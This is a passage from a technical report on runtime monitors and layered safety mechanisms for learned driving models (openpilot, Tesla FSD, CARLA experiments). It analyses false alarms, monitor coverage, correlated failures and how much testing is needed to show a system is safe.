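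Ten runs of 30 milliseconds each take 0.3 seconds if the car's computer can't do them in parallel, and a car at 50 mph travels 6.7 m in that time. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time driving, and that the faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical use. A network's ordinary confidence score can't replace these methods, because networks are often confident when they are wrong. The networks in an ensemble may also all make the same mistake if they share a gap in their training data.

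A monitor can also compare the model's output with a separate source. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that checks a camera network's output against lidar, and another that uses conflicts between two cameras to find missed objects. A simpler version needs only one camera and compares its successive images, since a real vehicle doesn't vanish and reappear several times a second. This would reveal the interrupted detections in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, but not a vehicle that the network never detected.

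End-to-end driving models produce fewer outputs that such checks can use. A network that outputs only a steering angle provides no list of objects to compare with lidar. A monitor could check whether openpilot's lane lines stay consistent, but this wouldn't show that the steering command is right, because openpilot doesn't use the lane lines to steer.

A forecasting monitor avoids this problem by predicting what the car will do. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, tested several forecasting networks on a simulated car and a simulated taxiing aircraft. For the car, the networks predicted the cross-track error, its distance from the line it should follow. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for forecasting, was the best at predicting imminent violations and needed an acceptable amount of computation.

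These forecasts give a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Suppose a car has 0.9 m of space on each side of its lane, and a forecast for three seconds ahead gives a 50% chance that the error stays below 0.5 m and a 90% chance that it stays below 1.1 m. A monitor that uses the 90% figure raises an alarm, while one that uses the 50% figure does not. Using the higher figure catches more lane departures but produces more false alarms.

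Forecasting takes account of the situation, so it can ignore errors that don't matter. For example, if a network mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian, the car still stops. A forecaster also may not need the training data or internal workings of a supplier's model, which Sharifi notes companies often can't access.

The main weakness is the short warning time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react to a three-second warning has only half a second left to correct the steering. If the model suddenly steers for a bend that doesn't exist, as in the first section's example, the car reaches the edge of its lane in 1.7 seconds. The forecaster has no earlier drift to detect, so only an automatic correction could prevent the departure.

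### A disagreement monitor step by step

Chen and colleagues built a disagreement monitor for openpilot. Its second model, a small neural network, predicts the next accelerator and steering commands from the last 20 control cycles (0.2 seconds) of data on the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the positions of the lane lines and previous commands. The researchers trained the network on driving without faults, so a large gap between its predictions and openpilot's commands suggests that something is wrong.

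The monitor repeats these steps 100 times a second:

1. Both models compute a command.
2. The monitor calculates d, the size of the gap between the two commands.
3. It updates a running total: S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + d − b), where b is a tolerance for ordinary disagreement.
4. If S exceeds a preset threshold, the second model takes control.
5. Once d falls below b, openpilot regains control and S returns to zero.

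Because S is a running total, a lasting disagreement soon triggers a takeover but a single odd command does not. Without the "max(0, …)", S would keep falling whenever the models agreed. After an hour of close agreement it would be far below zero, and a real failure might take minutes to raise it to the threshold.

The table uses invented values for a disagreement about acceleration, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s² and a threshold of 1.0.

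| Cycle | Gap d | Old S | S + d − b | New S | Model in control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | openpilot |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | openpilot |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | openpilot |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | openpilot |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Second model |

In the first cycle, the gap is within the tolerance, so S stays at zero. A larger gap in the second cycle raises S, and a small gap in the third lowers it slightly. Two large gaps then push S past the threshold.

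These five cycles last only 0.05 seconds, so a practical threshold would probably be much higher. With a threshold of 30, a steady gap of 0.8 m/s² triggers a takeover after about 50 cycles, or half a second. A gap of 0.3 m/s² takes three seconds, and a gap of 0.2 m/s² or less never triggers one. The monitor therefore responds quickly to large errors but can miss a small one that slowly carries the car out of its lane.

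The rule for returning control is less cautious than the rule for taking it, because one cycle of agreement is enough. If a faulty model swings from accelerating to braking too hard, its command may briefly match the second model's on the way. openpilot then regains control, and the disagreement has to build up from zero before control can be taken away again.

Chen and colleagues also make the generous assumption that the monitor's second model receives correct measurements from an independent or redundant sensor, even when openpilot's own are wrong. Suppose the car ahead is 20 m away but openpilot's network puts it at 58 m. The second model receives the correct distance and commands braking, so its commands quickly diverge from openpilot's. If it received 58 m too, both models would probably keep driving and the monitor would detect nothing.

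Much of the protection thus comes from the separate sensor. A car with one could compare the two distances directly or use the correct one for emergency braking. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the disagreement monitor prevented fewer crashes than the simulated driver or an AEB system with independent data did. A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong, and handing control to the second model helps only if it drives better in that situation.

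### Measuring whether an alarm helps

Researchers usually begin evaluating a monitor by measuring its detection rate, the share of the model's errors that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that trigger one. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. For a steering network, researchers first have to decide how far off the predicted angle must be to count as an error, because it is always slightly off.

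A monitor can score well and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Many papers report the detection rate at a setting where the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. If a camera takes 20 images per second, rejecting the other 5% causes an average of one false alarm per second. Averaging over several images reduces false alarms but delays genuine ones. It also helps less when consecutive images share the same misleading glare or shadow, as they often do.

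A monitor also needs to warn the driver early enough to respond. At 70 mph, an attentive driver needs about 4.5 seconds of warning to react and stop for a stationary vehicle. Many tests count an alarm two seconds before impact as a detection, but the driver would not have started to brake. AEB could still use those two seconds to reduce the impact speed.

Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures that include the consequences of an alarm:

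- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = performance without the monitor − performance with it

Each is an average over the situations in a test. The researchers have to define "safety" and "performance" for the system, for example as avoiding collisions and continuing to move. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the unmonitored model. If safety simply means not crashing, safety gain divided by that total is the monitor's coverage, the share of potential crashes it prevents.

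The researchers applied the measures to a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian in its path. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while effects such as smoke, rain or sun flare disturbed the camera image. One part of the monitor checked the image's contrast, and the other checked whether detected objects appeared or moved implausibly from one image to the next. An alarm from either part stopped the car.

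| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Crashes and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged on individual images. It caught 76% of the network's errors and rejected about 9% of the images that the network had handled correctly. But it was less effective at preventing crashes. Without the monitor, the car crashed in 15% of the runs, or about eight, and the monitor prevented only half of those crashes, or about four.

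The monitor also reduced the car's availability by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the run. Each run lasted 220 images, and at a false-alarm rate of 9%, the first false alarm would come after about 12 images if false alarms were evenly spread. A monitor that only slowed the car, or let it continue after a few normal images, would reduce availability much less. The simulation also made the monitor look more effective than it would be on a real car, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

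An unnecessary reaction can make a system less safe. Guerin and colleagues tested another monitor on images from drones choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor caught most of the unsafe sites, but sometimes rejected a good one when no other was available. A false alarm that stops a car in its lane on a highway is similarly dangerous.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used these measures to compare monitors for a car's perception system. Its own monitor uses fuzzy rules, which let a condition such as "poor visibility" be partly true. One of its safety cases concerns a stopped car ahead.

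*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combines three monitors for a network that helps aircraft land by camera. They check for operating conditions the system wasn't designed for, unfamiliar images and likely errors by the network. The network made errors on about 20% of the test images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. If that figure is the share of all images rejected unnecessarily, the monitors rejected about three good images for every bad one. A car in traffic has no fallback as safe as abandoning a landing and trying again, which a pilot can often do.

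Combined monitors work better where stopping is safe. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft-taxiing system with four monitors that prevented every runway departure in its test data. The system reacted by emergency braking, which is much less dangerous on a taxiway than on a busy highway.

Designing the response to a rejected input is especially difficult when the monitor is part of an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system. SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator, pairs a pedestrian-detecting neural network with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. If the monitor rejects an image, braking may be a false activation, but ignoring the image may mean hitting a pedestrian.

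In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for SMIRK's neural network, meaning the structured argument and evidence that it is safe enough. Their process called for 34 pieces of evidence, even though SMIRK was designed for only a narrow set of conditions. They also warned that simulated training data represents things other than pedestrians particularly poorly. A simulator may leave out the odd signs, reflections and shadows that cause false activations on real roads, so good results in simulation are weak evidence of how often the system would brake needlessly.

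### Why most alarms may be false

Like AEB, monitors look for rare events, so even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a driving model fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours, and its monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each minute of normal driving. The monitor would produce about 600 false alarms in those 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes). If it detects 90% of failures, about one alarm in 670 is real.

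With a 1% chance of a false alarm each minute, someone who drives 300 hours a year would get about 180 false alarms in that time but meet a real failure only about once every three years. Many drivers would learn to ignore the alert or turn it off. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm chance would have to fall to 0.0015% per minute.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. If every alarm stopped the car and one unnecessary stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, the 600 false alarms would cause 0.6 crashes. The monitor could prevent at most 0.9 crashes over the same distance, and fewer if some of the failures it detected would have been harmless.

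More false alarms are acceptable if the car reacts to them mildly. Slowing from 50 to 40 mph shortens the stopping distance from 31 m to 20 m at a deceleration of 8 m/s², and usually delays the driver only slightly. The car could also leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead while the alarm lasts, and brake hard only when another sensor confirms an obstacle. A vision-language model could choose the maneuver, as in *AutoAgent0*, but this adds another learned component whose choice needs checking.

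### Tesla's system for detecting degraded cameras

The best-documented model monitor on public roads is in Tesla's FSD. Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect when camera visibility was too poor. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its 2024 poor-visibility investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) of this monitor, covering an estimated 3.2 million cars.

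NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions in which the alert was missing or too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

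NHTSA suspects that some of the drivers didn't realize that FSD could no longer see properly or that they had to intervene. Public statements may have added to the confusion. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, quotes Elon Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. That fraction doesn't measure the monitor's overall coverage, because the investigation doesn't count crashes that earlier alerts prevented. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

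Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. A better image could reduce the driving model's need for a monitor in bright sunlight. The new processing is less likely to solve the problem of fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had installed the monitor's update or in which cars.

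In its July letter, NHTSA requested most of the information needed to judge the monitor. It asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and correctly ignored conditions, along with the thresholds that trigger an alarm. It also asked how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility, alert the driver and switch off. Tesla also had to report monthly mileage with FSD in use, which would help the agency calculate crash rates. Tesla's response was due on August 12, 2026.

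Two of NHTSA's questions suggest that false alarms have been a concern in the monitor's design. The agency asked about changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused, including whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is a false alarm, but a driver who is looking away is less likely to notice it when the cameras can't see the road.

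## Why the effects of separate layers cannot simply be multiplied

A driving model usually has more than one safety layer. A Level 2 car may have emergency braking, a driver-attention check and a model monitor, and its manufacturer needs to know how many crashes will still happen with all of them active. Crashes are too rare to count quickly, so engineers would like to test each part separately and calculate the crash rate from the results.

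### The case for multiplying

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the driving model and count the demands on the safety layers. Suppose there are 10 per million kilometers.
2. Test one layer on a large set of demands. Suppose it prevents 90% of the crashes.
3. Test another layer in the same way. Suppose it also prevents 90%.
4. Multiply. 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 leaves 0.1 crashes per million kilometers.

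After retraining the model, the engineers would repeat only the first step, because the layers themselves haven't changed.

Mobileye uses similar reasoning for the separate camera and radar-lidar systems in its driverless cars. It multiplies the two systems' probabilities of missing a critical object to get the probability that the car misses it. In an example from *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), each system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so both would fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the target of once in 10 million.

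If the failure rates of separate layers could be multiplied, far less testing would be needed. It takes about 30,000 hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing directly that the whole car fails less than once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page makes the same comparison, between tens of thousands of hours and hundreds of millions.

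Multiplying the effects of separate layers relies on two assumptions, both of which can be badly wrong. The first is that the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The second is that a layer's coverage stays the same when the driving model changes.

### Conditions that defeat two layers at once

Suppose a shared weakness makes both layers miss one demand in twenty, perhaps those involving a dark truck standing on an unlit road. Each layer still has 90% coverage, so it misses these 5% of demands and another 5% for reasons of its own. If those other misses are independent, they coincide on only about 0.3% of demands. Both layers therefore miss about 5.3% of demands, more than five times the 1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

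| How the two layers' misses overlap | Demands that both miss | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 0 |
| They are independent | 1% | 0.10 |
| One demand in twenty defeats both | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| They always coincide | 10% | 1.00 |

Every row of this table is consistent with two layers that each have 90% coverage. Adding a third layer with 90% coverage and the same weakness would barely help. It would leave 5.01% of demands uncovered, compared with the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three layers' failure rates.

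Engineers call such a shared weakness a common-cause failure. For example, if one camera supplies both the driving model and the emergency brake, mud on the lens can blind both. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from two separate cameras and from the driver. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, glare, dust or similar conditions appear to have caused both FSD and the monitor that should have detected the poor visibility to fail.

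Layers with different sensors can miss the same stationary object for different reasons. openpilot's lead-car training left out most low-speed frames, and many radar systems filter out stationary echoes, so a driving model and a radar brake could both miss a stopped car even if they share no components.

Some conditions also require the safety layers to act more often. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, model a crash as a road hazard that coincides with a system failure. They expect failures to be much more likely in hazardous conditions such as dense traffic and poor weather. The driver's checks also depend on the model, since people tend to supervise a better model less closely.

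Training two networks separately doesn't make their errors independent either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognize images and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means both networks fail on exactly the same images. On handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 for networks trained on the same data and about 0.58 for networks trained on separate data. Changing the architecture made almost no difference.

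When trained on separate data, each network misread about 10% of the letters. Multiplying the error rates predicts that both networks would misread 1.1% of the letters, but the measured correlation implies about 6.5%. That figure is almost the same for networks trained on the same data, because their errors were more correlated but each network was more accurate. Reducing the correlation therefore helps little if it is done by making each network less accurate.

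These were toy networks, and their correlations say little about a real camera and radar. In the same study, giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively. But when failures are rare, even a tiny correlation matters. If two systems each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with a probability of about

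ρp + p²

In Mobileye's case, p is 1 in 10,000 per hour. A correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as multiplication predicts. The car would then fail once in a million hours, which is ten times the target rate.

Mobileye's 2017 paper on RSS, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly addresses this problem by requiring only "approximate" independence, which allows the rate of joint failures to exceed the product of the separate failure rates by a limited factor. The researchers point out that fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss an object while the lidar may detect one that isn't there. This is a good reason to expect failures to be less correlated between different types of sensors than between two networks that analyze the same image.

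The design in the example would still meet its target if joint failures were ten times as frequent as independence predicts. It is hard to show that the factor is no higher than ten, because joint failures are too rare to count. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a correlation low enough to justify the full saving would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### When a better controller made the car less safe

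Terrosi and colleagues tested whether a safety monitor's coverage stays fixed as the driving model learns. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each saved version with the same monitor, a conventional program that used lidar to track obstacles and braked when one came too close for the car's speed.

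The tests combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per stage. The researchers first recorded the controller driving alone until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each recorded run with the monitor and let it brake in the last 2 seconds before the crash. The replay ensured that the monitor faced the same crash. In an ordinary second run, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and changed what it met afterwards.

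With twice the normal number of vehicles, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

On its own, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller, but with the monitor attached, it crashed 18% more often.

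At stage 2, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometer and missed 0.17. At stage 5, it prevented 0.31 and missed 0.20. The extra training removed many crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, while crashes that it couldn't prevent became slightly more common.

The car with the monitor was also less safe at stage 5 than at stage 2 in the other three traffic conditions, by 4% to 14%. Averaged over all four conditions, it crashed 0.154 times per kilometer at stage 2 and 0.174 times at stage 5. An engineer who assumed that coverage was the same at stage 5 as at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometer at stage 5, which is 39% too low. The same assumption would have worked between stages 1 and 2 in normal traffic, where coverage was 76% both times.

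The fall in coverage is too large to be chance, but the 18% increase is less certain. There were 600 runs per traffic condition and each ended at the first crash, so the comparison uses at most about 150 missed crashes at stage 2 and 240 at stage 5. The increase is more credible because the results agree across the four conditions. However, the researchers followed only one controller through training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a training run would have this effect.

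The controller was also very immature, and even at stage 5 it crashed about every 2 to 3 km. A mature driving model makes far fewer errors, and nobody can tell from this experiment how its mix of errors would change from one version to the next. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of its size in real cars.

The study also ignored crashes the monitor might cause, because the researchers counted its earlier alerts as false alarms but did not let them trigger the brakes. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds at ten steps per second. A real car that braked so often would probably be hit from behind. The stage 5 controller triggered slightly fewer false alarms than the stage 2 controller, so including crashes caused by false alarms might narrow the gap between the two.

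No study cited here repeats the experiment with a mature driving model. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports the closest later result, but there the vehicle changed instead of the controller. A safety shield, which blocks a learned controller's unsafe actions, relied on assumed values for the vehicle's mass and braking force. The simulated vehicle collided when it was heavier or had weaker brakes than those values. Correcting the values eliminated the collisions, although the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. This fix is harder to apply to a retrained network because engineers can measure a car's new mass, but no single number describes the network's new mistakes.

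### Coverage depends on the errors

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyzed systems in which one program does the work and a checker looks for its errors. A given checker either catches a particular error in a particular situation or doesn't. Its coverage, the share of errors it catches, is the average of these outcomes, weighted by how often the main program makes each error. Retraining the program changes the weights, so it can change the coverage of an unchanged checker, in principle to anything from 0 to 100%.

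Suppose a braking layer prevents 95% of crashes into stopped vehicles but only 30% of crashes with vehicles that cut in. The table shows demands and crashes per million kilometers for three versions of a driving model.

| Driving model | Demands from stopped vehicles | Demands from cut-ins | Layer's overall coverage | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 82% | 1.80 |
| Retrained, cut-ins unchanged | 1 | 2 | 52% | 1.45 |
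| Retrained, more errors in cut-ins | 1 | 3 | 46% | 2.15 |

The model in the bottom row produces 60% fewer demands than the original, but more crashes remain. Applying the old coverage of 82% to its 4 demands would predict 0.72 crashes, a third of the actual number.

The middle row shows that a fall in coverage can be harmless. The layer looks much weaker only because the model now handles most of the easy cases itself, and the car as a whole is safer. The car becomes less safe only if retraining adds errors that the layer misses. Popov and Strigini conclude that an improvement is guaranteed to help only if it fixes some failures and introduces no new ones. Retraining can rarely guarantee this, because it adjusts the whole network and may change its behavior in situations it used to handle well.

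Multiplication can also give the wrong result when nothing has been retrained. Suppose a car does 80% of its driving by day, when its model produces 5 demands per million kilometers, and 20% at night, when it produces 25. The braking layer prevents 90% of crashes by day and 50% at night. Averaged over distance, the model produces 9 demands per million kilometers and the braking layer prevents 82% of crashes. Multiplying 9 by the remaining 18% predicts 1.6 crashes per million kilometers. But the actual total is 2.9, with 0.4 from daytime driving and 2.5 from nighttime driving.

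The missing 1.3 crashes come from the covariance between the demand rate and the coverage, which measures how the two vary together:

crashes left = average demand rate × (1 − average coverage) − covariance

Here the covariance is negative because the layer works worst where the model fails most, so subtracting it increases the calculated number of crashes. If the layer worked best at night, the covariance would be positive and multiplication would overestimate crashes. An engineer can avoid this error by calculating day and night crashes separately and adding them. But wet nights differ from dry ones, and each further division leaves less data for measuring coverage in each condition.

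Popov and Strigini raise the same problem for fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a signal or a program to see how the safety mechanisms respond. The results apply to real operation only if the injected faults resemble the real ones in kind and frequency. That resemblance is plausible for computer faults caused by radiation, because testers can expose the hardware to a stronger dose of the same radiation. But testers usually don't know which software mistakes occur in real operation or how often, so fault injection may not even rank two designs correctly.

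### When multiplying is legitimate

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the kind of design found at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B to show when two probabilities can be multiplied. The plant has two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and far simpler.

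Their solution is to multiply the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand by the probability that the simple channel's design contains any fault that could make it fail. They assume the worst case, in which a simple channel with such a fault fails whenever the complex one does.

Under that assumption, the whole system fails on a demand only if the complex channel fails on it and the simple channel is flawed. Whether the simple channel is flawed is fixed by its design, so a difficult demand can't make both events more likely. If the true probabilities of these events are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 respectively, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

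In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and the same doubt, for example about a misunderstood requirement, may affect both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate term for causes common to both channels:

probability of system failure ≤ C + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is flawed)

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. In this example, that doubles the total to 2 in 100,000, and improving either channel could at most bring it back to 1 in 100,000. Shared sensors are one source of failures that affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which was caused by faulty sensor-filtering software that had no independent backup.

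This bound is not useful for most of a car's safety layers. The lidar monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment missed at least a quarter of the crashes in most tests, so the probability that it was flawed was 1. The bound is then the same with or without the monitor, although the monitor prevented most crashes. The bound is better suited to a device like openpilot's panda, which is simple enough to verify thoroughly, but the panda protects only against commands that exceed its limits.

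In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. This standard is more realistic for software, but a braking layer that has to recognize objects in rain and darkness still falls far short of it.

### How much driving a direct test takes

The alternative is to test the complete car and count its crashes. If no failure occurs, the distance needed is

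distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / highest acceptable failure rate

Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is no higher than the 0.1 per million kilometers in the two-layer example would take about 30 million kilometers without a crash. This distance is about 3 divided by the crash rate.

Deaths are much rarer, with a US rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Showing that a car does better takes 272 million miles without a death, or 431 million if one occurs. Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, used a slightly lower death rate and arrived at 275 million rather than 272 million, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Kalra and Paddock also concluded that some safety claims would require hundreds of billions of miles, which the fleets of the time would need decades or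 centuries to drive.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so a large operator can now complete the least demanding of these tests. But the formula assumes that the car doesn't change during the test, and a company that updates its software every few weeks drives only a small part of that distance with each version.

Testing perception alone takes less driving but requires people to label the images. For a car ten times safer than a German driver, the test would need 1.5 trillion labeled images, at a cost of more than €1 trillion, even under Gottschalk and colleagues' most favorable assumptions. Using two independent perception systems would reduce the number to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

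Evidence gathered before a road test can shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from an assessor's confidence that the car already meets its design goal, and otherwise assume the worst. Suppose the goal is one death per 9 billion miles, 100 times better than the US average. Under their formula, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car is safer than average. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs about 472 million.

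The initial confidence needs its own evidence, for example from verification of the safety layers. If it comes from multiplying the layers' coverage, the errors in that calculation will also affect the conclusions of the shorter road test. Retraining the model can also undermine that confidence, because the layers then have to handle different failures.

Records from the road can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor whose log shows that it failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, even a more detailed log can't show whether the braking was necessary.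 Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the paper cites Terrosi and colleagues' replay method as one way to do so.

They also describe recent methods for carrying evidence from one software version to the next, some of which assume that the new version is an improvement. In the CARLA experiment, the stage 5 controller was an improvement on the stage 2 controller, but the car with its monitor did not improve. A manufacturer that wants to use these methods therefore needs evidence that the whole car has improved. At a minimum, it could run the old and new models through the same simulated scenarios with every layer active and compare the crashes that remain.

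## Simulation tests of several layers together

A simulator can put a driving model through the same failure many times, with different safety layers switched on each time. Chen and colleagues did this with openpilot by corrupting its perception. They counted the crashes prevented by emergency braking, a driver, command limits and a learned monitor, alone and in several combinations.

### Scenarios, faults and layers

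The researchers ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, on a dry highway in clear morning light. The car cruised at 50 mph and caught up with a slower vehicle that started 60 or 230 m ahead. openpilot first drove six scenarios with nothing corrupted.

| Behavior of the vehicle ahead | Crashes in 20 runs without a fault |
|---|---|
| Holds 30 mph | 0 |
| Speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 0 |
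| Slows from 40 to 30 mph | 1 |
| Brakes suddenly from 30 mph to a stop | 10 |
| Holds 30 mph while another car cuts in | 1 |
| Moves to the next lane and reveals a second vehicle | 0 |

openpilot thus crashed in 10% of the runs without any fault, mostly because it entered a curve too fast to stop for a vehicle braking there.

The researchers then corrupted openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, its desired curvature, or both. The distance fault made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 m farther away than it was. The curvature fault changed the desired curvature by 3%, enough to alter the steering angle by up to 10 degrees. The researchers ran each combination of scenario, starting distance and fault ten times, for a total of 120 runs per fault.

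With no safety layers, all 360 runs ended in a crash, which here means a forward collision or a lane departure. Lane departures include both collisions with vehicles alongside and cases where the car left its lane without hitting anything. The distance fault caused 99 forward collisions and 21 lane departures, because some cars took bends too fast or swerved around a car that cut in. The curvature fault caused only lane departures. The two faults together caused 115 lane departures and 5 forward collisions.

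The simulated driver follows fixed rules. The driver brakes after a forward collision warning, an unexpected acceleration or a cut-in, and also when the car is more than 10% over the speed limit or the gap is shorter than one car length. The driver steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane departure warning or when the car comes within 0.5 m of a lane line. Each response starts 2.5 seconds after its cue. A driver who brakes for the vehicle ahead doesn't steer around it.

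The simulations tested two versions of AEB: one used openpilot's own distance estimate, even when it was corrupted, and the other used an independent distance source that was always correct. The command limits copied those of openpilot's panda device. The learned monitor was the disagreement monitor described earlier, which hands control to a second neural network.

### Crashes prevented

| Active layers | Distance fault | Curvature fault | Both faults |
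|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AEB | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| AEB on openpilot's data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Learned monitor | 32.5% | 40% | 23% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and AEB on openpilot's data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command limits and independent AEB | 100% | 53% | 52% |

For the distance fault, AEB's data source mattered more than any other factor. With correct data, AEB prevented every crash, including the lane departures, because it slowed the car before the bend or swerve. It prevented fewer than one in five crashes when it used the corrupted distance estimate.

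The 100% result comes from a simulation with favorable conditions. The simulated AEB brakes much earlier than a production system could, and its independent data source never misses a vehicle or misjudges a distance. In most scenarios the vehicle ahead also keeps moving at 30 mph or more, so the car has to slow by only about 20 mph to avoid it. The result shows that correct data arrived in time to prevent these crashes, but not how often a real radar or second camera would supply correct data.

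Independent AEB also seems to have helped the driver. The driver braked in 62 of the 120 runs when only command limits were active, and in 112 once independent AEB was added, probably because the collision warning then also used the correct distance. AEB braked in 100 runs instead of 120, apparently because the driver had dealt with the danger first in the other 20.

Under the distance fault, the learned monitor cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. The second network takes over the steering as well as the accelerator, and it was poor at staying in the lane. A test that counted only forward collisions would have shown a 98% reduction and missed the increase in lane departures.

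### How braking prevented lane departures

AEB cannot steer, yet it prevented about 40% of the crashes that the curvature fault caused. In those runs the car was accelerating toward the vehicle ahead while it drifted. AEB reacted to the closing gap and stopped the car before it left the lane.

This protection requires a vehicle in front. All six scenarios include one, but a car can misread a bend on an empty road, where AEB has nothing to brake for. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about lane departures in general.

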